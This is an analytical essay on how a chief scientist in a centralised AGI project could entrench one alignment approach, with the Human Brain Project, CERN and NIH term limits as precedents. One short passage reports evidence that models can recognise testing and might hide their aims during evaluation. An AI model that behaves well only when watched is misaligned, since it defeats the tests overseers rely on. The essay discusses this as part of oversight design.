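# Checks on a chief scientist's authority inside a directed AGI project

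## What a chief scientist controls in a directed AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Private companies do most of the work towards it today, in separate research programmes, but some politicians and advisers want to bring that work together in one place. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme like the Manhattan Project (Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called for a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a design for one.

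A directed AGI project is a single organisation that develops AGI under one research leadership, which answers to governments or to a board. Its chief scientist is whoever sets the research direction, whatever their formal title. Much of that direction concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when they cannot check its work. Researchers disagree about how hard alignment will be. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the AI company Anthropic's view that it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible.

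Alignment researchers also disagree about method. An alignment paradigm is a shared view of what the alignment problem is, which methods address it and what counts as evidence of success. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers against a written list of principles, and its supporters judge it largely by how the model then behaves. Interpretability researchers study what a model computes internally, partly because a deceptive model might behave well throughout testing. Other researchers want to build systems with mathematical guarantees about their outputs, and they do not accept good test scores as a substitute for proof. Evidence that convinces one group may not convince the others, so whoever chooses a project's paradigm also chooses how its success will be judged.

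A minority agenda is a line of alignment research that the leadership does not favour. Entrenchment means that a paradigm keeps its position because its holders control resources, posts and tests, whatever the evidence. Competition between companies gives some protection against this, since a rival with a better method can expose a poor one. The protection is weak because companies copy one another, and customers reward useful products long before anyone knows whether the alignment methods behind them will work for stronger systems. A directed project could remove even that protection. William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) sets out a plan under which member countries would stop training the most advanced models for AI research outside the project. He has since grown more hesitant about the idea. One reason, given in a footnote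 to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, is that he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

### Why a project may want one strong scientific leader

The case for concentrating scientific authority rests partly on speed. Petropoulos and colleagues' model is ARPA, the US defence research agency now called DARPA, which gives individual programme heads wide freedom and keeps the chain of command short. They blame added bureaucracy for the agency's weaker performance in later years. They also think only internationally recognised figures could attract the staff and political support that a new institution of this size needs. Delay may also make a project less safe. MacAskill warns that a more bureaucratic project could fall behind its competitors or lose control of its AI through incompetence.

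In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a Core Memory podcast interview, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen argued that staff in a large research group need to know its core priorities. OpenAI then had about 500 researchers and about 300 projects. Chen counted it as good leadership to tell a team plainly that its project will get no funding for now. His best example was the company's work on reasoning. More than two years earlier, OpenAI had bet on language models that think through a problem before they answer. The bet was unpopular at a time when existing training methods worked well and few people saw a need for anything else, but it succeeded.

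Chen had an interest in this account, and the bet he chose succeeded. The example supports giving a leader the authority to fund an unpopular idea. It lends much less support to letting a leader shut out other ideas, because reasoning was the minority agenda when the work began. OpenAI also had close rivals when it made the bet, and their products would have exposed a failure.

Having one leader also makes responsibility clear. Petropoulos and colleagues complain that many public institutions audit small sums closely while nobody can explain why a large programme began, and that no leader answers for it when the programme goes wrong. If one named person sets the research direction, the appointing body (the board or council that can hire and dismiss the chief scientist or the head of the project) knows whom to question and remove. This works only if the appointing body can tell that the research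 has gone wrong, and a chief scientist has considerable influence over whether it can.

### The five levers

Research leaders can entrench their paradigm by controlling compute and budget, hiring and promotion, the tests that define success, and what staff may publish or share, and by using their access to the body that appoints them.

Compute is the computing capacity used by experiments and training runs, and in AI research it matters at least as much as money. Every one to two months, Chen and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reviewed and ranked all 300 projects, and they allocated compute to show staff what the priorities were. An alignment method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so a team with little compute cannot find out whether its idea scales. A low ranking can therefore lead to the limited results that seem to justify it. Chen also said that exploratory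 research took more compute than training the finished models did, but that total does not show how many rival approaches shared the compute.

The leadership decides who joins the project and who advances in it. Researchers who doubt the favoured paradigm may never receive an offer, and those already inside learn which work brings promotion. The press report *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* quotes an unnamed person familiar with OpenAI's research, who complained that life outside the central teams becomes "increasingly political". Chen, an OpenAI executive, rejected the complaint and pointed to hundreds of bottom-up projects on long-term questions. An anonymous complaint and an executive's denial are weak evidence about OpenAI. But an unhappy researcher there can take the same idea to another company, which would not be possible in a directed project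 with no rivals.

Control of the tests is harder for an outsider to notice. Hastings-Woodhouse points to evidence that models can distinguish testing from real use and might hide their aims during evaluation. If a chief scientist accepts only behavioural tests as evidence of alignment, a model that behaves well under observation passes, and the interpretability team, which exists to detect hidden aims, has no measure on which it can show progress. Ordinary career pressure distorts tests too. After Meta's language model Llama 4 flopped in 2025, the team behind it faced accusations of fudging its benchmark results, according to Small (2026) in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'*.

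Meta released its Llama models for anyone to download, so outsiders could run their own tests. A directed project would probably keep its strongest models secret, for sound security reasons, and the people who classify the work would then also decide which outside scientists could criticise it. Under the CERN for AI blueprint, the project's leadership would assign each programme to a lower or an upper security tier, with very limited outside collaboration in the upper tier. Petropoulos and colleagues want secrecy to be the exception and would treat hiding information without a clear security reason as grounds for ending a programme, but the same leadership would judge whether the reason was clear.

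Finally, the leadership talks to the people who can dismiss it, and dissenting staff usually do not. A board of government representatives cannot follow the technical work for itself, so it learns about the project through reports and briefings, most of which management writes. Petropoulos and colleagues want the representatives to have independent expert advisers so that they do not depend too heavily on internal staff.

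These powers reinforce one another. For example, a chief scientist might sincerely believe that training on written principles, checked by behavioural tests, will solve alignment. Interpretability gets a small share of compute and produces results only on small models. The project's tests do not measure those results, so the people who produced them are rarely promoted, and some leave. Researchers who favour the main approach fill the senior posts and sit on the committees that choose next year's tests. Because the models are secret, no university group can repeat the neglected experiments at full scale. The appointing body then receives a report that the main approach has met every agreed target and that interpretability has little to show after two years. The report may be accurate and everyone may have acted in good faith, but the appointing body lacks evidence that could have counted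 against the main approach, because nobody had the compute to produce it.

### Title and control

The person with the title of chief scientist may not be the one who holds these powers. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was for years Meta's chief AI scientist and led FAIR, its fundamental research group. Meta built large language models even though he thought they were a dead end on the way to superintelligence. He described his part in the first Llama model as "very indirect" and said that a separate team had built the later versions since early 2023, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI's Yann LeCun says he played only an indirect role*. In July 2025 Meta named Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of its new Superintelligence Labs, where chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said Zhao would "set the research agenda and scientific direction", according to Briefly's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun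 clarifies his role*. LeCun replied that his own role had not changed, which left Meta with two chief scientists. The reorganisation also moved LeCun from reporting to the chief product officer to reporting to Alexandr Wang, the head of the new division, as Fortune (2025) reported that November. LeCun had left the company by January 2026.

In a related case, Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team while he was the company's chief scientist, but someone else controlled the supply of chips. The team aimed to use AI systems to help align stronger ones. Fortune (2024) reported that it never received the 20% of compute that OpenAI had promised.

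A rule that limits "the chief scientist" can therefore constrain the wrong person. If a government puts a term limit on the scientific director while the head of infrastructure allocates the compute, the paradigm may outlast several directors. Proposals for a directed project can have the same problem, because their organisation charts often leave it unclear who would control what.

### Who sets the research direction in three proposals

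Petropoulos and colleagues propose putting research under a Director of Research, one of five directors who would jointly make all internal decisions. An Executive Director would lead the five and could overrule, appoint and dismiss the others. Programme Directors would each run an ambitious programme for five to seven years with considerable freedom, after a three-month trial in which they defend their plan to the leadership and independent experts. The institution would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Its mission includes trustworthy general-purpose AI, but it would work alongside private companies, so it would lack the monopoly that makes entrenchment most dangerous.

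The mission statement calls for diverse research paths, and a success rate of one programme in ten would be acceptable if the successes were large enough. The examples of foundational work include both interpretability and architectures with mathematical guarantees, but the portfolio does not have to contain rival alignment paradigms. A director who expects nine programmes in ten to miss their goals has little reason to close one over poor results, but can also close almost any of them without looking unreasonable.

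MacAskill models his proposal on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Governments would invest in the project and vote in proportion to their equity, with the United States holding 52% of the votes. The project would contract one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and, in the main version of the plan, the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. These decisions include which company gets the contract, when to deploy a model, and what constraints to put on the "model spec", the document that states how the AI should behave.

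The model spec settles what the AI should be aligned to. The major decisions do not include how researchers achieve that alignment or how they would know they had succeeded. A dispute over research agendas would therefore be decided either by a simple majority, which the United States could supply alone, or by the contractor. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes this division as deliberate, with other countries influencing a small number of decisions while the United States can "call the shots day to day". The chief scientist would probably be the contractor's head of research, whom the governors neither appoint nor dismiss. The governors' strongest sanction would be to change contractor, which would be very costly partway through the development of AGI. Contracting several companies with different methods could preserve rival paradigms, but MacAskill leaves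 the number of companies open and does not require their methods to differ.

Hastings-Woodhouse considers a project under direct US government control, and she is the only one of these authors to build variety into the structure of the alignment work. Each safety agenda the project pursues would have its own team, because nobody knows which agendas will yield results. The teams would meet regularly and could merge behind one direction if it looked especially promising. She does not say who would decide on a merger or whether a team could refuse, which matters because a merger can close a minority agenda without openly cancelling it.

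Her project would also have a board of technical experts with binding authority, so it could block decisions rather than only advise on them. Congress would empower the board to approve or forbid training larger models and certain internal uses of them. Its authority would be limited to technical safety. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the board, the safety teams, the project leadership and a division that handles geopolitics a role in choosing safety research agendas, but she doesn't rank them or explain how they would settle a disagreement. The process is clearer only for the period when AI systems do much of the research themselves. The safety teams would then write a plan listing the agendas for automated work, and the board would have to approve it.

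The board would also influence the paradigm indirectly. Before each major step, technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. The argument could rest on, for example, an understanding of the model's internals or a formal proof. By accepting some kinds of evidence and rejecting others, the board would take over part of the chief scientist's control of the tests. But board members could share the chief scientist's paradigm, so it matters a lot who picks them.

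### Closing a minority agenda under the CERN for AI blueprint

The blueprint from Petropoulos and colleagues has the most detailed chart of the three, so a reader can follow a single decision through it. Suppose the Director of Research wants to close an interpretability programme in its third year and give its compute to the favoured approach. Five bodies could have a say in the decision.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Power that bears on the closure |
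|---|---|---|
| Programme Panel | The Director of Research | Evaluates the programme and advises the Director |
| Mission Alignment Board | Member states choose the first members, who propose their successors for the states to approve | Advises on the initial selection of programmes; audits strategic matters |
| Scaling and Deployment Board | Member states | Advises on scaling and release; audits safety and security practice |
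| Executive Director | Member states | Overrules and can dismiss the Director of Research |
| Member Representative Board | Each member state nominates one representative, whom a supermajority must approve | Replaces the Executive Director |

The expert panel is involved earliest. Its members are independent specialists who may well defend the programme, but the Director of Research appointed them and receives their advice. The Mission Alignment Board (named for the institution's mission, not AI alignment) is better placed to object, since the leadership does not choose its members. However, its only role in choosing programmes is to advise the Director of Research at the start. Petropoulos and colleagues describe no procedure for ending a programme early and name no outside body that must consent. If the board regarded the closure as strategic, it could audit the decision and publish part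 of its findings free of management influence, but it could not order the programme to continue.

Only the Executive Director could directly order the Director of Research to stop the closure. That is a real check if the two disagree, but the blueprint makes disagreement less likely by letting the Executive Director choose the leadership team. An Executive Director who picked the Director of Research for a particular scientific vision will seldom step in to protect the alternative.

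Above them, the member states can replace the Executive Director, and the threat of this might be enough. But they would have to know and care about the closure. Day-to-day operations are outside their remit and the leadership reports to them quarterly, so they could first learn of a closure three months later, from a document the leadership wrote. By then the team may have dispersed. Replacing the head of a multi-billion-euro institution over one research programme would also be drastic, and the blueprint suggests a weighted supermajority for major decisions. A new Executive Director would still have to reverse the closure and rebuild the team.

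A programme's security tier would affect who else found out that it had ended. A lower-tier programme would usually run through universities and other partners. Their scientists could protest in public, as neuroscientists did over the European Union's Human Brain Project, and could perhaps continue the work with other funds. An upper-tier programme would nearly always be run in-house, where few outsiders would notice its end.

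The Director of Research may never need to close a programme formally, because its term runs out after five to seven years and the leadership can decline to start another in the same field. The blueprint's 25% floor for foundational research would not prevent this, because a new foundational programme in the favoured paradigm would also satisfy it.

Under the proposal by Petropoulos and colleagues, the Mission Alignment Board would draft a Responsible Governance Plan that ties changes in governance to triggers agreed in advance. The plan could require a vote of the member states if the last programme in a rival paradigm is closed. Both the member states and the Executive Director would have to approve the plan, so the Executive Director would have to accept this limit on the leadership's own powers.

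## How the Human Brain Project curbed one scientist's control

The Human Brain Project was a ten-year European research programme that began in October 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion. It is the closest documented precedent for a dispute over research direction inside a directed AGI project. It grew out of one scientist's idea, and a small group controlled its core budget. Within a year and a half, a revolt by neuroscientists had ended that group's control.

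Henry Markram of EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, launched the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate a small column of rat brain tissue on an IBM supercomputer. In 2009 he told a TED audience that a simulation of the whole human brain was possible within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (2015). In January 2013 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, chose his proposal, the Human Brain Project, as one of two "flagship" projects, and Markram coordinated it from EPFL. The consortium grew from 80 member organisations at the launch to 112 in March 2014, according to EPFL's *HBP Summit Showcases Successes of Year One*.

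### A dispute between paradigms

Markram wanted to understand the brain from the bottom up. The project would gather data on genes, cells and connections, combine them in models, and run the models on supercomputers. *Brain in the Shell*, Haueis and Slaby's philosophical study of the project's planning documents, explains that its leaders thought neuroscientists had already produced most of the data the project needed, so they planned fewer new experiments and more modelling. Researchers would eventually experiment on the simulated brain, using virtual brain scanners and simulated drugs.

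Cognitive and systems neuroscientists usually start from something the brain does, such as finding the way through a maze or choosing between two options, and run experiments on people or animals to find out which circuits and computations are responsible. They find a simulation useful when it tests a hypothesis. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, objected that Markram's simulations had no biological hypotheses to test. They also pointed out that nobody had the detailed map of connections between neurons needed to constrain a simulation. Other critics compared the plan to copying a computer's hardware atom by atom, from which you would learn little about the software.

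The two groups therefore disagreed about what would count as success. A modeller could regard a simulation that integrated all the known data as a great achievement, while an experimentalist would ask what it explained. Haueis and Slaby describe how the modellers' standard could protect their approach from criticism. Researchers who value computer experiments above tissue experiments can treat the lack of a matching laboratory result as a strength, because the simulation has gone beyond what laboratory methods can reach. According to Scientific American, Markram called the project a "paradigm shift" and dismissed his critics as unwilling to embrace it.

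His supporters had a reasonable argument too, since many biologists had also opposed the Human Genome Project and turned out to be wrong. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had a well-defined goal and faced mostly technological obstacles, whereas nobody could say exactly what a simulated brain was for.

### Why the formal checks failed

In principle, several bodies could have restrained Markram. The project had a board of directors, a three-person executive committee, and internal and external advisory boards, and the Commission reviewed its progress.

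The mediators who later investigated found that Markram chaired every decision-making, executive and management body. He supervised the administration that supported these bodies, appointed the management team and ran daily operations. He also belonged to all the advisory boards he reported to, according to Nature's editorial on the mediators' report (2015). An adviser who doubted the simulation plan would have had to say so in front of Markram, who had originated it and controlled much of what the advisers learned about it.

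Markram and two other scientists controlled the board of directors and, through it, the distribution of money across the consortium, according to Scientific American's account of the mediators' findings. Markram's project and those of several other board members benefited from the board's funding decisions. A director who challenged another group's share could therefore expect that group to challenge theirs.

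The Commission stood outside this structure and could intervene. Thomas Skordas, who ran its flagship programme, told Nature that the Commission monitored the projects closely. But it had judged the original proposal through a secret jury of 25 experts, with at least one neuroscientist and the others from different fields. It also wanted the flagships to help European industry catch up in computing. Frégnac and Laurent asked why it had given nearly all the design, management and decision power to one academic institution and three investigators, two of them from that institution. According to Scientific American, the Commission began to mention governance problems only after the scientists protested in public.

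The project had also been losing critics from the start. In the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), the protesters wrote that many laboratories had refused to join because the approach was too narrow, and that later withdrawals narrowed it further. Markram told *Nature* that the criticisms represented a minority view among the participants. That may have been true, but partly because many of the people who disagreed with him had left or never joined.

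### The revolt of 2014

At the end of May 2014, while preparing the project's second and much larger phase, the executive committee decided to drop cognitive neuroscience from the core programme. It also planned to end research on non-human primates. Stanislas Dehaene, the neuroscientist who led the cognitive subproject, withdrew on 30 May. According to Frégnac and Laurent, all 18 of the subproject's principal investigators resigned.

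On 7 July, 154 scientists sent an open letter to the Commission. More than 800 people eventually signed it, including Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize later that year. The signatories wanted an open review of the second phase by publicly named reviewers, some of whom would stay on to make sure the project followed their recommendations, according to Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan* (2014). If the Commission could not arrange this, they argued, it should move the money into individual research grants.

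They also threatened to boycott the project's "partnering projects", pledging not to apply for them and to urge their colleagues not to either. The Commission had promised only about half of the €1 billion, and scientists across Europe were supposed to raise the rest from national funders for these partnering projects, which the Human Brain Project's management would approve. A boycott threatened the project's data as well as its budget, because a simulation built on existing results needed laboratories willing to share them. Frégnac and Laurent warned that the planned databases could stay empty.

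The first official replies conceded little. The project's leaders said that the letter divided the field and invited the signatories to a scientific discussion (NeuroLogica Blog, 2014). Robert Madelin, the senior Commission official responsible, was "pretty confident" of a satisfactory solution within a couple of months (Horizon 2020 Projects, *Madelin responds to Human Brain Project criticism*, 2014). The Commission defended the project's right to set its own scope but agreed to examine its management (Science|Business, *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU*, 2014). Within weeks, it had taken up the complaint about governance and left the choice of paradigm to the project.

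At this point the advisory boards recommended that the leaders of the 13 subprojects elect a chair who did not lead a subproject, and elect the executive committee for terms of no more than three years. Markram accepted these proposals. The advisers clearly understood the conflict of interest, but they proposed a remedy only when the dispute was becoming public. Zachary Mainen, a neuroscientist in Lisbon who helped to organise the letter, thought the proposals did not fix the main fault, because the project would still represent its executive board rather than its members and the wider field.

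### Who began the mediation

In September 2014 Philippe Gillet, the provost of EPFL, became president of the board of directors. The next month the board decided to start mediation under Wolfgang Marquardt, the director of Germany's Jülich Research Centre. These dates come from the project's slides for a meeting with its funders, which FLAG-ERA published as *Human Brain Project Board Of funders* (2015).

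Other accounts differ. In September 2014 the French bioethics site Gènéthique reported in *Human Brain Project* (2014) that the Commission had just appointed a mediator. Research Professional News later wrote that the Commission had requested the mediators' report, and Scientific American wrote that Markram started the process in March 2015. That date cannot be right, because the mediators published their report on 19 March 2015. The slides are the best evidence on who made the decision, although they give the wrong year for the report. In Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* (2015), Mainen, who had no reason to flatter the project, also said that the project had organised the mediation. The Commission may well have pressed the board to act.

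If the slides are right, the board that the mediators later criticised also started the inquiry into itself. Its new president came from Markram's university, so a change of personnel alone probably doesn't explain the board's decision. The board was facing a boycott, and the Commission had not yet approved the second phase.

### The end of the three-person executive

The board voted on 26 February 2015 to disband the executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). The committee's powers passed to the 22-member board. The vote came before the mediators or the Commission's reviewers had published their findings, and Science|Business described it as a pre-emptive strike.

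In the Commission's review, published in early March, a panel of 19 experts called for "important corrective actions" and for decision making that was "simple, fair, and transparent". They also credited some subprojects with decent progress. In slides for their funders that September, the project's managers called the review positive and said that the project had met many of its first-year goals. The slides acknowledged the crisis and the need to reduce the concentration of power, but they still made the review sound much milder than it was.

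The mediators were harsher, and all but two of the committee's 27 scientists agreed with the critics on almost every point. They considered whole-brain simulation premature and wanted the project to concentrate on software and hardware that other neuroscientists could use. They wanted cognitive and systems neuroscientists to help develop and test these tools on specific problems, such as how animals navigate. The mediators also thought the project had made a mistake by excluding research on non-human primates, which could have helped connect findings in mice with the human brain.

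The committee was not entirely neutral, because one of its members, Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, had signed the open letter. This is a reason for caution about its scientific verdict, on which experts could reasonably disagree. It does not undermine the findings about who sat on which board, which anyone could check against the project's records.

### What the reform changed

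By the autumn of 2015, the reform had removed Markram from the executive leadership, and management had told him not to speak to the press. The new executive director, Christoph Ebell, told Scientific American that Markram had stopped attending internal meetings and sent a representative instead. A working group that included directors of CERN and the European Space Agency had drawn up new governance rules. The project also planned to create a separate legal entity so that no single institution could dominate it. Every group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for funding every two years.

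Simulation, the favoured approach, fared better than its founder. According to Nature's editorial, the mediators reported that most of the board of directors thought the mediation advice would turn a "visionary project into an average one". These directors regarded simulation as the project's unique selling point. When the board abolished the three-person executive committee, it therefore moved power to a larger group that mostly shared the committee's scientific preference. Several board members had also benefited from their own funding decisions, a conflict of interest that the transfer did not by itself remove.

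According to Science|Business, the project restored cognitive neuroscience to its core programme and chose four new projects through an open competition, with €8.9 million to spend over two years. That was only about a tenth of the €89 million in EU funding planned for the next two-year phase, according to FLAG-ERA's slides. The critics' approach gained a protected share of the money, but most of the project's direction stayed the same.

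When the Commission and EPFL signed a new framework agreement in late 2015, Dayan said the project had adopted a "substantial fraction" of the governance advice, but that only a "minor-to-modest fraction" of the scientific advice had led to meaningful change. His praise for the governance reforms makes his complaint about the science more credible, although he was judging how far the project had followed advice he had helped write. Alexandre Pouget of the University of Geneva, another signatory, said he could not tell from the agreement whether the project meant to rethink its simulations.

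Marquardt declined to say whether the project should have adopted more of the advice, because he saw himself as a mediator, not a reviewer. Nobody on the committee was responsible for checking that the project carried out the committee's recommendations. The signatories had asked for such follow-up in July 2014, when they proposed that reviewers stay involved after the review. The Commission could still refuse to renew the funding, but it had shown little interest in judging the science.

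The project's later history doesn't clearly vindicate either side. By 2020 its final phase centred on EBRAINS, a digital research infrastructure that it wanted neuroscientists elsewhere to use, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Human Brain Project announces new phase* (2020). This is close to what the mediators had recommended, but the mediation may have sped up a change already under way. Frégnac and Laurent had complained in 2014 that the project was becoming an expensive exercise in database management, and in 2015 its managers were already describing it as a future infrastructure. The project never produced a simulated human brain. The related Blue Brain Project released a simulation of 30,000 rat neurons in 2015, which critics thought revealed nothing new, according to an article excerpted in Downes.ca's *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise*.

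After the project ended, the Commission published an expert evaluation, which Helmholtz announced under the favourable headline *Successful Pioneering Work*. The Jülich centre belongs to Helmholtz, a German research association, so Helmholtz had a stake in the result. Even a very positive evaluation could not show what European neuroscientists would have discovered if the Commission had spent the same money on individual grants.

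### The Graphene Flagship and the BRAIN Initiative

The Commission chose the Graphene Flagship in the same competition, with the same jury and a similar budget. It aimed to develop uses for graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. The leaders of all its subprojects sat on its executive board, and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden coordinated the network only loosely. The project caused little controversy. If the Human Brain Project had worked this way, Dehaene would have had a vote on the decision to cut his field. He might still have lost, but the other leaders would have had to reject his arguments openly, knowing that their own subprojects could be next.

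Governance was probably only part of the difference. Graphene was a known material and the flagship had an engineering goal, so its members had less reason to disagree about their aims. Alignment is much closer to brain research in this respect.

The US BRAIN Initiative, which President Barack Obama announced in April 2013, is a better scientific match. American neuroscientists also worried that it was badly conceived and would take money from other research. Scientific American reports that, in response, its organisers put it on hold for a year while a panel of 15 experts held public workshops. The programme then concentrated on new tools for measuring and stimulating the brain, and many teams competed for its grants through peer review. No single person could remove a whole field from the programme, although Scientific American concedes that peer review tends to favour established paradigms.

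Scientific American judged the initiative the more successful of the two in 2015, when both were still young. Modic and Feldman, in *Mapping the human brain*, caution that politics and institutions shaped the two programmes differently despite their apparent similarity. The initiative avoided having a dominant chief scientist mainly because it had no chief scientist at all. An AGI project could not easily do without one for its largest training runs, which need a great deal of compute under one plan. It could do so for much of its alignment research, where separate teams can pursue different ideas on smaller models, provided that each has enough compute to test its best results at scale.

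### Why the revolt worked, and what a secret AGI project would lack

The protesters worked for universities, Max Planck institutes and national research agencies, so Markram did not control their jobs. Dehaene could leave the project and still run his laboratory near Paris. An alignment researcher who resigned from a directed AGI project with no rivals would lose their salary and access to the most capable models.

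They also knew enough to object. Outside neuroscientists could see without the project's internal data that nobody had a complete map of the brain's connections, and the decision to cut cognitive neuroscience was public within weeks. The project was not very open, and Frégnac and Laurent doubted that all its partners had even seen the 180-page draft of the next agreement. But in a secret AGI project, the few people who knew about a similar cut might break the law by organising a protest.

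Publicity mattered because the Commission had presented the project as a showcase for European science. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*, Mainen called the letter a "wake up call" to the Commission and said he wanted the public to know that the project did not represent neuroscience. Publicity could also embarrass a government running an AGI project, but only if information leaked, and the government could respond that national security prevented it from discussing the matter.

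The boycott was the protesters' strongest source of leverage, and it depended on an unusual budget that required outside scientists to raise half the project's cost. Few governments would fund an AGI project that way. The nearest equivalent is a threat of mass resignation, because an AGI project would need scarce researchers, especially at the beginning. That threat would weaken as AI systems took over more of the research.

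The executive committee's decision was also unusually easy to oppose, because it cut an entire field at once and gave 18 senior scientists the same grievance on the same day. If the committee had reduced their budget by a fifth each year, each laboratory might have decided separately when to leave, and there might have been no letter. A chief scientist who has studied this case could make cuts gradually instead.

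The protesters also had time. The executive committee was dissolved nine months after the cut, and the new agreement took more than a year. Brain research could be delayed that long, but an AGI project might train and deploy a new generation of models before its mediators reported.

The protest also came while the Commission was deciding whether to fund the second phase, so the critics had a deadline and an official who needed an answer. A secret project's appointing body could copy this feature quite easily by releasing money in stages and requiring the chief scientist to defend the research plan before each one. Each review would still need someone who understood the rejected alternatives, and in Europe those people were heard only because hundreds of their colleagues outside the project had signed a letter.

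## Term limits and the power to dismiss

Henry Markram lost control of the Human Brain Project only after hundreds of scientists had protested in public. Under a single fixed term, his authority would have ended on a date known in advance, and nobody would have needed to threaten a boycott. An appointing body can also dismiss a leader before the term ends, but that is much harder, because the body must first judge that the leader should be removed.

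A term limit removes a chief scientist on a fixed date, whether or not anyone thinks the research has failed. Government representatives can enforce that date even if they cannot follow a dispute between interpretability researchers and supporters of behavioural tests. To dismiss a chief scientist over the research, they have to conclude that it is going wrong, usually from reports that the chief scientist's own staff wrote, and then defend that conclusion to people who know more about the research than they do. But because a term limit requires no judgement of the research, it removes good leaders as reliably as bad ones.

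### How a term limit works

The founding agreement or the leader's contract sets the length of the term, and a separate rule may forbid a second term, allow a set number of terms, or allow any number. With unlimited renewal, the term is closer to a scheduled review than to a limit. Renewal lets the appointing body keep someone who has done well, but it also gives the leader a reason to please whoever decides on renewal. For example, a chief scientist who hopes for a second term may put off an experiment that could expose weaknesses in the favoured approach.

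Replacing a chief scientist through a term limit or dismissal may not change the project's paradigm if the outgoing scientist nominates the successor or hired every plausible candidate.

The rules should also specify what an outgoing chief scientist keeps. They might retain a research team, a share of compute, a seat on an advisory board and the loyalty of everyone they promoted. The project has good reason to let them continue doing research, since few people will understand its models as well. But if they still sit on the committee that ranks projects for compute, they keep one of the main powers of the position.

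### CERN's five-year terms

CERN has changed its head on a fairly regular schedule for decades. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the Council of member states appoints a Director-General "for a defined period" by a two-thirds majority of all members and can dismiss them by the same majority. The Convention does not fix the length of the period, but CERN's web page *Director-General* gives five years as the usual term.

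The Council has made exceptions. According to the dates in Wikipedia's *Director-General of CERN*, Herwig Schopper served for eight years in the 1980s, Rolf-Dieter Heuer served for seven, and Fabiola Gianotti served two full terms from 2016 to 2025. CERN advertised the term that began in January 2026 as "a single fixed period of five years". The same notice set out a long handover. Applications closed in May 2024, the Council planned to appoint in December, and the person chosen could spend 2025 getting to know CERN while the incumbent was still in charge.

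Several other rules make it hard for a Director-General to entrench an approach. The Council sets scientific policy, and the Director-General attends its meetings without a vote. Two-thirds of all member states must approve any change to the definition of a major programme, such as the building of a new accelerator. The Council's president serves for one year at a time and can win re-election only twice in a row, which limits how close the president and the Director-General can become. Because of these other checks, it is difficult to say how much the five-year term contributes.

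CERN also has many people who could replace its head. It employs about 2,600 staff, but some 12,000 scientists from almost 100 countries use its facilities, so the Council can find a respected physicist who knows the laboratory and owes nothing to the current head. A secret AGI project with no rivals would have few such people to choose from, and fewer each year as outside researchers became less familiar with its models.

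### Renewable terms at the US National Institutes of Health

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of medical research. The directors of its 27 institutes and centres can shape whole fields, and many control budgets of more than $1 billion a year. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, nearly all of them have served five-year terms. The exception is the director of the National Cancer Institute, whom the president appoints. The U.S. Code's *Directors of national research institutes* sets no limit on the number of terms and lets the government end an appointment early.

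In 2003 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended that Congress limit NIH institute directors to two five-year terms and the head of NIH to two six-year terms. Nobody adopted the proposal, according to Undark's *Do America's Top Health Research Officials Stick Around Too Long?* (2026). In 2019 NIH announced a 12-year limit for the 272 laboratory and branch chiefs who run its in-house research, but it had not put the limit into effect by September 2025. Robert Cook-Deegan, who has written on NIH's history, guesses that the agency's leaders disliked the 2003 idea and let it lapse. If he is right, an AGI project should write its term limit into the founding agreement, before it has leaders who could do the same.

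Tenures grew longer without a cap. Three of the 17 institute directors who started in the 1960s served for more than a decade, compared with seven of the 16 who started in the 1990s. Anthony Fauci ran the infectious disease institute for 38 years. Most of these directors started long before the 2016 law, so their tenures are a poor test of renewable terms.

Cook-Deegan thinks a leader's policies can harden over time. His example is Claude Lenfant, who directed the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute from 1982 to 2003 and funded very little research on tobacco control, although smoking kills more people through heart and lung disease than through cancer. The National Cancer Institute funded much more. This is one scholar's reading of one career, but a project with a single alignment programme would have no other programme to take up what its leader neglected.

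In 2025 the Trump administration used its powers over these posts on a scale new to NIH. That spring it fired five institute directors or put them on leave, and all five have since lost their positions, according to Undark's *At NIH, a Power Struggle Over Institute Directorships Deepens* (2026). It removed others by not renewing their terms. The health department refused to reappoint Walter Koroshetz, who had led the neurology institute for about a decade, even though NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called his performance "exceptional". Fierce Biotech's *NIH instability grows with exit of neuro director* reported that his exit would leave 14 of the 27 units under interim heads.

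A renewable term therefore allows the government to remove a director by letting the term expire, without showing that the director did anything wrong. Some conservatives would say that this is how accountability should work, since they had long objected that unelected insiders controlled NIH's money for decades. A strict cap on years served would have met much of that objection without letting anyone choose which directors to remove. But it would also have created more vacancies for an administration to fill, so a cap protects research only if successors are chosen well.

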